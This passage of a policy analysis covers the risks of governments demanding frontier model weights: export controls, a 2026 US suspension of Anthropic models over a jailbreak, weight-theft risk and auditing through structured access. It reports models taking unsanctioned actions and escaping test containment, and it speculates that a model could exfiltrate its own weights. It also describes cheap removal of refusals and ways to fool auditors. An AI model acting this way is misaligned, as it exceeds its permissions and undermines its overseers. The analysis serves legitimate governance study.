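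China's system is the closest to a market-access condition, because every company must pass before launching. The EU can examine a general-purpose model much more deeply, but it doesn't have to examine the model at all before people start using it. A government could combine the two by requiring an examination with the EU's level of access before companies release the few most capable models. No government in the table does this now.

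The lack of published results is a weakness in all of these laws. A hospital choosing between two AI models can't find out from the AI Office how either did in an evaluation, and it would learn from the Chinese register only that both had passed. Regulators could withhold the dangerous details and still publish the kind of redacted reports that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

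## Whether an importing state can obtain the material

A developer that doesn't want the EU to examine its newest model can choose not to sell it there. Even if a developer is willing to cooperate, its own government may not let it. The argument's fourth claim therefore also depends on how much the developer wants the importing country's business and on that country's relations with the developer's home government.

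### The company's choice

Suppose a ministry allows a model to be sold only if it receives a copy of the weights. Let V be the profit the developer expects from that country over the model's life. Let q be the added probability that the weights reach a competitor or a thief because the ministry has a copy, and D the amount the developer would lose if they did. The developer gains by complying if V > qD.

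An invented example shows how much the size of the market matters. Suppose ministries in a small country and a large one make the same demand and guard their copies of the weights equally well. If q is 2% and D is $20 billion, the developer's expected loss is $400 million in either country. It would rather leave the small country if it could earn only $100 million there. If it could earn $3 billion in the large one, it would hand over the weights and still come out $2.6 billion ahead.

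The developer can also offer the small country an older model. Suppose last year's model would earn $60 million there, and a leak of its weights would cost only $1 billion. The expected loss is $20 million, so the developer makes $40 million by selling the old model and delivering its weights. The ministry can audit that model, but richer countries are already replacing it.

A ministry can improve its chances by asking for less. If its auditors work on the developer's own computers, q is much smaller, and the developer may agree even for access to a small market. D is harder for the ministry to influence or even to know. Developers have an incentive to exaggerate it, and it includes the risk that other governments will make the same demand once one has succeeded.

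The developer will also consider whether the ministry would block the sale. Blocking it would hurt the country's own hospitals and businesses, so a developer that expects the ministry to give in can refuse to disclose the material and wait. Apple refused China's request for its source code and continued to sell phones there.

### Products that companies have held back

There is no well-known case of a leading AI developer leaving a country because the government demanded its weights. The closest evidence comes from privacy and competition disputes, mostly in Europe, in which companies delayed or withdrew AI products.

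At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. That June, Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard. The reason is unusually well documented, because the Irish regulator confirmed that Google had not given it the privacy assessment it wanted. Google launched Bard in the EU in July. In both cases the regulator asked for something fairly easy to provide, and the company provided it within weeks.

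The reasons for other delays are harder to establish. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would hold back its new AI features from the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and argued that having to make its products work with rivals' products could endanger users' privacy. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that Apple wanted to avoid competition. The features reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025, although the law had not changed. The same update added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so ordinary translation work may have caused part of the delay.

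Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming models for images and text in the EU, because it found European regulation unpredictable. The licences for two later generations of its Llama models barred people and companies based in the EU from using these models. But Meta was willing to release them in Britain, whose data protection law is almost the same as the EU's. This suggests Meta worried more about how European regulators would apply the law than about what it required.

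These companies gave up European sales, at least for a while, over demands much milder than handing over a copy of the weights. Most came back, but that doesn't mean they would after a demand for weights, since providing a privacy notice takes little effort and a leaked model can't be recovered. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, AI companies are already reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator.

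### When disclosure counts as an export

American export law covers information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which commercial items with possible military uses need a licence before they go abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), exports include sending an item out of the country in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, an inspection counts as a release if it reveals technology or source code to a foreign person.

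Suppose a French ministry agrees not to take a copy of a developer's code and instead sends an engineer to California to read it on a locked computer. Legally, the developer is exporting the code to France. Many exports don't need a licence, but if the United States has restricted exports of that code to France, the developer needs permission for the visit even though no file leaves the building.

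Remote testing is legally safer. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has traditionally held that a foreigner's use of software on an American server is not an export, as long as they can't download the software and don't receive code or controlled technology. On that view, an auditor abroad can send a model questions without a licence.

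The model's answers may still be subject to export controls. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes an experiment in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The article argues that the developer is the exporter in such cases, even if the user tricked the model. If a foreign auditor tests whether a model will explain missile guidance and it does, the developer could therefore be in breach of export law.

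For a time, American law also restricted the export of model weights directly. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS created a control category for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* reports that exporters would need a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS would presume approval for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, and denial for all other destinations, including India, Brazil and 17 of the EU's 27 members. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not cover open-weight models.

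The Trump administration never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the congressional watchdog, found that the rule was still law and the department had only stopped enforcing it. BIS removed most of the rule, including the category for weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

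An American developer could now probably send its weights to a friendly government without a licence, unless the US government intervened. But *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) points out that American items on no control list are still subject to restrictions on particular users and uses. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter.

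### The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary.

The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models were unaffected.

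The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

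*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a very different account. It reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic obviously had an interest in playing down the danger, but it named the models and reported a specific result that the government could have checked.

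There were other theories about the order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions Anthropic's long quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and a claim that the company had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. If that claim is true, it matters a good deal here, because South Korea was one of the 18 allies on the 2025 list.

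The Commerce Department did not publish its legal reasoning. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely used an "is informed" letter and finds its legal authority plausible, at least on its face. Model weights fit export law best, but a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive them. A ban on all foreign use went further than export law traditionally had. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that bill would have been less necessary if the law already covered such access.

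On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the Commerce Department's decision to security promises like these.

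Foreign governments had very little influence on the suspension. European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at a G7 summit while it was in force, but according to RUSI they didn't discuss the order. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's description of the order includes no exception for foreign safety testers, so an inspector from the institute would have lost access along with everyone else, even inside Anthropic's office.

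A similar order might be easier to issue next time. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. Anthropic could use that data to cut off foreigners while its American customers keep their access, which would spare the American government most of the complaints from voters and businesses at home. Foreign customers may have to rely on the courts. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access.

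### Britain's interrupted access

The American government interfered with foreign testing more directly in September. Anthropic had already kept a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from the AI Security Institute and announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until the American government had tested them.

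Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the request the testers' second setback that month.

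The American position justifies a delay of only days or weeks. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs a country's power stations, that country will want to fix them before many other people have the model. But the companies had already released Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models when the request became public, so keeping them from the institute would not have kept them from hackers.

In October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The companies and the White House had not yet commented when Reuters covered that report in an article carried by the Straits Times. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which supports the Telegraph's report. The public record doesn't show why the White House changed its mind, so other countries can't learn from it how to regain access.

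### What other countries could expect

Britain had about as good a claim to access as any foreign country could. It is a close intelligence partner of the United States, its testers were experienced, and it wanted to run tests without keeping copies. It still lost access for several weeks. A request for a copy of the weights would almost certainly have gone worse.

A friendly country that is not among the closest US allies, such as India, should expect more difficulty. The 2025 rule is no longer in effect, and a different administration wrote it, but it shows how American officials sorted countries when they had to draw up a list. The EU faces a separate problem because the AI Office works for all 27 members and employs people from many of them. Under that rule, approval to send weights to Belgium would not necessarily have let a Polish official in Brussels see them.

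An importing state can't solve this by threatening larger fines. If American law forbids the disclosure, the company must either leave the market or break one country's law. American penalties are severe. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million in February 2026 over exports without a licence. That was twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allowed. In the earlier calculation, such a penalty and the threat of prosecution would add to qD. Few markets would be large enough to make up for both.

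China has even less to bargain with, because the leading American developers have mostly given up its market and so have little reason to hand over their weights for access to it. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024, and Anthropic extended its own ban to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies in September 2025.

The United States would face a similar obstacle if it wanted closed Chinese models. In 2020, when Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation technology to the list of exports that need its approval. It could add model weights to the same list.

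An importing state might do better to negotiate with the company's home government than to pressure the company. Export controls are increasingly part of such bargaining. According to Miller Chevalier, the United States suspended a rule on the foreign affiliates of blacklisted companies in response to its trade talks with China. A country with something to offer could ask for a standing licence that lets named auditors examine named models. But a government that grants access as a favour can withdraw it in the next dispute, possibly in the middle of an audit.

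### Where importing states have more leverage

Large markets can still get a lot of material from developers, as long as the home government doesn't object. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that companies had registered more than 700 models under China's rules for public chatbots by the end of 2025, and takes this as proof that review before release is compatible with a fast-moving industry. The registrations are good evidence for that, but weaker evidence that foreign developers would accept deep inspection, because most of the registered models come from Chinese companies that can't easily leave China, and the procedure doesn't normally require weights.

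Small countries that can't get the weights alone could get them by acting together. Ten countries like the small one above, each worth $100 million to the developer, together offer $1 billion, which is more than the expected loss of $400 million from one copy. This works only if they share that copy. If each country demands its own, and each copy has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The expected loss then rises to about $3.7 billion, and the developer leaves all ten markets.

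The ten countries would therefore have to trust one auditor, as EU members already do to some extent with the AI Office. A joint demand might also be harder for the United States to block, since blocking it would offend ten governments at once. But the United States could be more suspicious of a group that includes countries it distrusts as well as close allies, so the group might have to be smaller than its members would like.

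Some suppliers give away their weights. The day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised its freedom from borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro soon published an open model built on one from Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser see these releases as responses to the American order, but Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the order probably changed the advertising more than the product. There is demand for such models, though. By their figures, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

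These alternatives also strengthen an importing state's position with American developers, because it can refuse a sale and its hospitals and businesses will still have models to use. Those models may be worse, however. Froman describes them as a step behind the most advanced ones and thinks they carry extra risks. A country that uses them has the weights and can audit them for as long as it likes, but it still lacks that access to the more capable American models that its citizens may be using over the internet.

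A state can require an open-weight developer to disclose more than the weights, such as training data or internal test results, as a condition of doing business there. Z.ai or Alibaba might well agree to win customers from American rivals. If a developer refuses, the state can keep its model out of government offices and block its paid services, but it can't easily stop people from running copies they have already downloaded.

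## How disclosure could spread dangerous models

A country that downloads an open-weight model adds no risk of theft, because anyone can already get the weights. But when a ministry requires a developer to hand over the weights of a closed model, it creates another copy that could be stolen. The argument's fifth claim is that this added risk is acceptable. That depends mostly on how many copies exist and how soon an equally capable model will be free to download.

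### What a thief gets

Someone who steals source code usually still has a lot of work to do before they can use it in an attack. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ took source code from Microsoft, which responded that it didn't rely on secrecy to keep its products safe. To attack Microsoft's customers, the hackers would have had to find a flaw in the code and exploit it before Microsoft sent out a fix.

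Stolen weights are useful almost immediately. In the standard work on protecting weights, the American research institute RAND (2024) writes that a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use them. RAND adds that the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and that the thief may be able to infer it from them. It cites estimates that training GPT-4 took $78 million of computing power, while running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

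A model's safeguards do little to stop someone who has stolen its weights from misusing it. The input and output filters are separate programs, so the thief can leave them out. The model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests, but a little further training removes most of these refusals. In 2023 researchers did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights for less than $200. The developer can't patch a stolen copy, see what people use it for or switch it off.

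A company that gives a ministry a copy of its model can't get that copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. In February 2023 Meta began giving its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both leaks came from people outside the company who had received a copy, so nobody had to break into Meta or Mistral. Both companies had distributed these models fairly freely, so a careful ministry should be less likely to leak one.

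The size of the file offers only limited protection. In a compact format that uses one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The file also fits on a portable drive that a visitor could carry out in a pocket.

The holder can greatly slow the transfer by limiting how fast data leaves the building. At one megabit per second, still enough for about 40 pages of text every second, the same file would take three months. Source code is far smaller, so this limit would hardly slow its theft.

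### How the risk grows with the number of copies

Suppose each holder of a copy of a model has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n holders leaks it within t years is 1 − 0.98ⁿᵗ. If the developer has the only copy, the chance is 2% in one year and about 10% in five. If nineteen ministries each demand a copy, there are twenty holders, and the chance is about 33% in one year and 87% in five.

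The 2% is an illustration. Nobody knows the true figure, because few leaks of closed models have become public and a spy agency that steals one has good reason to keep the theft secret. The figure also varies between holders. If one of the nineteen ministries is careless enough to have a 25% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in the first year rises from 33% to about 49%. Once the developer has delivered the file, it has no control over that ministry's security.

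The holders' risks are also not independent. If all twenty used the same storage software and could leak only through a flaw in it, they would leak together or not at all, and the chance of any leak would stay at 2% a year. A holder that doesn't leak in the first year may be more careful than the others, so the five-year figure may be too high. But a determined thief who fails at one ministry will try the next, so having many holders still helps the thief.

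Ministries could greatly reduce the risk by deleting their copies promptly. If each of the nineteen kept the weights for six weeks instead of a year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 6%, including the developer's own 2%. This assumes that they delete every backup and that no thief gets in during those six weeks.

### Security levels and who meets them

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry to work out how someone might steal a model's weights. It identified 38 routes, many of which need no remote hacking. A thief could bribe or blackmail an employee, get an accomplice hired, or plug in a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device.

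Some of these routes become easier when an outsider receives a copy of the weights. RAND lists extra copies that are less secure, vendors with access to information, and misuse of access that the organisation approved. A ministry that stores the weights and hires a contractor to test them opens all three routes.

RAND also defined five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

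| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, a record of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying difficult even for authorised users, constant attempts by hired testers to break in |
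| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks |

A ministry that receives the weights on portable drives and leaves them there wouldn't even reach SL2. SL2 also doesn't protect against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. Keeping the drives in a locked room would therefore provide only a small part of the security RAND describes.

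The leading developers aim for roughly SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not state hackers who specifically target the company. The measures included early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published that July, asks developers to plan for insiders and for outside attackers without state backing.

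OpenAI and Anthropic may not have reached SL3. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of both companies. Two people familiar with the matter put them at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below it. Either way, a skilled government team has a fair chance of stealing their model weights.

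A state that can already steal a model from its developer gains less from a second copy held by a ministry, which weakens one objection to disclosure. Criminals may gain more, because a ransomware gang that can't break into the developer's systems may be able to steal the model from the ministry.

An audit could also make theft less likely. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how well a developer protects its models. Suppose an audit leads the developer to fix enough weaknesses to cut its yearly risk of theft from 2% to 1%. A ministry with a 1% risk of its own could then hold a copy without raising the total above the original 2%. But auditors can inspect the developer's security without receiving a copy, and then the total would fall to 1%.

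### How well governments keep secrets

Governments have published much less than developers about how well they would protect a model. EU law requires officials and their outside experts to secure what they receive, but a developer can infer little from that duty about which attackers they could stop. No ministry or government testing institute seems to have a public rating on RAND's scale.

The best-protected parts of a government might well protect a model better than a technology company would. They have classified networks, vetted staff and intelligence services that know how foreign spies work. The British centre that reviewed Huawei's products held the company's source code for years, with no public report of a leak. That record is encouraging, though code review gave outsiders less to steal than a model's weights would.

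But American intelligence agencies are among RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. In the most relevant case, the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a collection of its hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of them in April 2017. A month later, attackers used one in WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

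Like model weights, the NSA's tools worked for anyone who had the files, and nobody could take them back. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw before the attack, so people who had updated their computers were safe. But a single software update can't protect people against everything a stolen AI model can do.

An undetected theft is harder to deal with. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A ministry could honestly report that it had never lost a model while a foreign agency was already using a copy stolen from it.

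### Mistakes by outside testers

Companies and institutes that specialize in testing AI models also make security mistakes. In early August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, the independent company that ran the test (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). It was the third such disclosure in a few weeks, according to CBS News (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*).

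Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report on protecting weights, according to the company's *Securing AI Model Weights*. If a company with this expertise can accidentally connect a model to the internet, so can a ministry doing this work for the first time.

Meta did not report any loss of weights, so the case is evidence about how easily containment fails, and only indirectly about theft. But such a mistake would be more serious if the tester stored the weights on the same network as the running model. A model that is good at breaking into computers could try to reach its own weights and send them out, or an outsider could get in through the same opening.

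Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long such a mistake can go unnoticed. In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real systems during tests built by a single outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

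Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a different kind of problem in tests where it deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs over four days in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm.

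Audits for dangerous abilities often require fewer safeguards and more freedom than customers get. A ministry's auditors would therefore handle the model in a more dangerous form than customers do.

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely and think companies can limit the danger with technical, legal and physical safeguards. They also point out that an evaluator can leak other things, such as ways around a model's filters, and that the probabilities a model gives for its next word can reveal details of its architecture. But one of their main safeguards is an interface that lets evaluators study a model without having its weights, so their conclusion doesn't easily apply to a ministry that insists on its own copy of the weights.

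### Why the added risk might be small

A stolen model matters less if thieves can soon download one that is just as capable. Raschka (2026) measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the time between the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index of AI progress and the day the open weights became public.

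Several leading open-weight models were about two to six months behind closed models at release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, 93 days after a closed model had reached the same score.

Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, based on its index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is slightly longer than Epoch's.

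The gap looks wider on tests whose questions developers can't see. Across 17 sets of tests, *How far behind are open models?* found open models four to six months behind on the public sets and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers may have trained some open models on the public questions or very similar material, which would make those models look more capable than they are.

Suppose open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, and a ministry receives a closed model on the day of its release. If the ministry's copy leaks at a random time in the following year, there is a two-thirds chance that an equally capable open-weight model is already available. Otherwise, the leak gives criminals an average head start of two months. The average head start across all such leaks is only about 20 days, and most copies would never leak.

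Open-weight models can also already do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which one such model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Criminals who can download a model like this have less need to steal one from a government ministry.

This argument is strong for a model that is several months old. The ministry's copy might add so little danger that even a modest improvement in safety would justify it, although auditing an old model is also less useful. For an open-weight model, the fifth claim is true almost by definition, because protecting one more copy achieves nothing.

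### Models that haven't been released

The argument is much weaker for the models that a safety regulator would most like to see. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, and notes that their developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Its staff were making heavy use of the more capable one.

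An auditor who wants to find a danger before customers do needs the model before its release, which gives anyone who obtains a leaked copy a longer head start. Suppose the ministry receives the weights three months before release and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months after it, a gap of seven months. If the copy leaks at a random moment in the year after delivery, the average head start is about two months, three times as long as if the ministry had received the weights at release. The longer gap makes a leak more likely to happen before the open-weight model appears and lengthens the head start from each such leak.

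The period just before release can also be when defenders most need time, because a thief with the new model could exploit flaws in widely used software before the software's makers fixed them. The Firefox experiment shows that even a short delay in installing a published fix can be dangerous.

Average scores can also hide differences in the abilities that matter most. An open-weight model might match a closed one on a broad index and still be much worse at designing a pathogen. The regulator would need to compare the two on that skill, but may not be able to until it has received the closed model. It could instead test the closed model through an interface first, then decide whether having a copy is worth the risk.

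An equally dangerous open-weight model may also not follow. Its developer might find the same danger and decide not to publish the weights, or might remove the relevant material from the training data. A leak would then release something the public might otherwise never have had.

### Code, training methods and weights

Demanding code is less immediately dangerous than demanding weights. A thief who has only the inference code can look for ways around the filters but has no model to run, and the developer can change the filters once it learns of the leak. Training code is more sensitive because it often contains methods the developer spent years working out.

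*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to these methods. It explains that someone who steals a weight file can use that one model immediately, while someone who steals a method can improve every model they train later. One of its examples is training on human feedback, which turned models that merely continued a text into useful assistants. Someone who had stolen that technique before it was public would not have gained a working model, but could have used it to improve each new model they trained.

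A thief who steals a training method also needs data, skilled engineers and a great deal of computing power to use it. A terrorist group would get little from a better way to train a trillion-weight model, but it could rent enough chips to run a stolen model. A rival company or a government with its own data centres might prefer the method, because good methods can save a lot of computing power. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

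Methods are also harder to contain. The important part of a method may fit into a few sentences, so limiting outgoing data and searching for portable drives would not stop an auditor from leaving with it. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally pass on such knowledge.

Asking a developer for the weights, the inference code and the training code together is riskier than asking for any one of them alone. A recipient with all three could run the current model, get around the filters on the official version and start building a successor. A regulator would do better to decide what it wants to find out and ask only for what it needs. For example, it has no reason to demand the weights if it only wants to know whether a filter exists.

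### When the receiving state is the misuser

A state can misuse a model without any leak, and better security would only help it keep the misuse secret. The ministry could protect its copy perfectly, finish the safety tests and then give the weights to the country's intelligence service. The service could remove the model's refusals and use it to break into foreign networks or search citizens' private messages for signs of dissent.

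When RAND considers theft by states, it mostly assumes a foreign government acting in secret. It warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating on their own soil. A private laboratory that holds a model for the ministry could hardly refuse to hand it over to armed police with a court order, even if it might refuse to share it with criminals.

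The 2% estimate would be badly wrong for such a state because it treats a leak as an accident that each holder tries to prevent. Deliberate misuse depends on what the government wants and who can stop it. It is reasonable to expect an intelligence ministry that already receives reports of software flaws before companies have fixed them to ask for the model too.

A state can also misuse a model that it can only access through the developer's interface. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could get help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. But the developer can often monitor that access and end it. Once the state runs the model on its own computers, the developer can no longer monitor or stop its use.

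The developer's home government may be tempted in the same way. American security agencies already use advanced American models, and foreign governments have no way to check how. A foreign government that depends on such a model has a legitimate reason to want its own copy, because the United States has shown it can cut off foreign users within hours. An importing government could reasonably ask why it should be trusted less than the United States.

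Each additional government that has a dangerous model and might misuse it adds to the risk, whatever the first government does. If an importing state with independent courts and a free press can demand a model's weights as a condition of sale, other states can make the same demand and cite its law as a precedent. A developer can refuse states it distrusts and lose those markets, but refusing gets harder the more those markets are worth.

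Nobody outside a government could confirm that it had kept a promise to delete its copy of a disclosed model, because someone might have made another copy.

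## Inspection without handing over a copy

A government that never receives a model's weights has no copy to guard or delete. Auditors can still fine-tune the model, read its activations and attack its safeguards while it stays on the developer's computers. This already makes doubtful the argument's sixth claim, that a government without a copy would learn too little because no safer route gives auditors as much. Auditors find it harder to make sure that the developer's computers run the right model and report its behaviour accurately.

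### Interfaces built for auditors

An ordinary API accepts a prompt and returns an answer, but a developer can extend it to let auditors use many white-box methods without holding the weights. This is called structured access. To check for sandbagging, an auditor uploads a few correct answers, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on them using its own computers, and the auditor gives that copy the test. The auditor can also request the activations from a chosen layer, or send a steering vector and its strength and get back the steered model's answer.

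The more numbers the interface returns, the more it reveals about the model. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies d activations by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every possible next token. There may be 100,000 scores, but they all depend on the same d numbers, so the lists of scores can vary in only d independent ways. Someone who collects more than d complete lists can calculate d, the width of the model. Charnock and colleagues cite this kind of analysis as a way for evaluators to work out a model's size and architecture.

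A developer can limit the leak by doing more of the calculation itself. An auditor with a trained lie detector needs only v · h, so the interface can return that one number instead of thousands of activations. The developer can also train the detector on examples the auditor supplies.

Such an interface adds little to the computing the tests require, but someone has to build it, secure it and answer the auditors' questions. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may not have staff with the right experience to spare, and suggest standard terms and a single person to coordinate each evaluation.

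The auditor can't tell from the interface which model is answering. A dishonest developer could connect the interface to a safer model or swap individual answers, as in the earlier experiment with small classifiers. The developer may also be able to read the auditor's questions. Under the EU's July regulation, the Commission can order a developer to turn off logging, but it has to trust that the developer did so.

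### Supervised rooms

Auditors who need logs, code or board minutes can read them at the developer's office. The developer gives each auditor an escort, a monitored laptop and a temporary account with access to only the relevant files, and records what the auditor opens.

For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers, whose members read the other company's secrets but take no part in business decisions that those secrets could influence. Auditors can also divide the work, so that one studies the training methods, another studies the security, and neither sees all the material.

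In the room, auditors can compare the company's claims with its original records and question the people who wrote them. They can't easily tell whether someone removed a file before they arrived, but they can compare records that should agree. If the training logs account for 10 million chip-hours and the data centre recorded 13 million, the company has to explain the other 3 million, which might have gone to an undisclosed model.

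At the Huawei centre, specialists working in a building owned by the company produced harsh findings, but they had years to do it. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* adds that the incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI law, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly, so the investigators presumably had little leverage over the terms of their access.

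Some evaluators could work inside a company for months. They would get much deeper access than visitors, but daily contact with the people whose work they were judging could make them less independent.

### Computing that neither side can read

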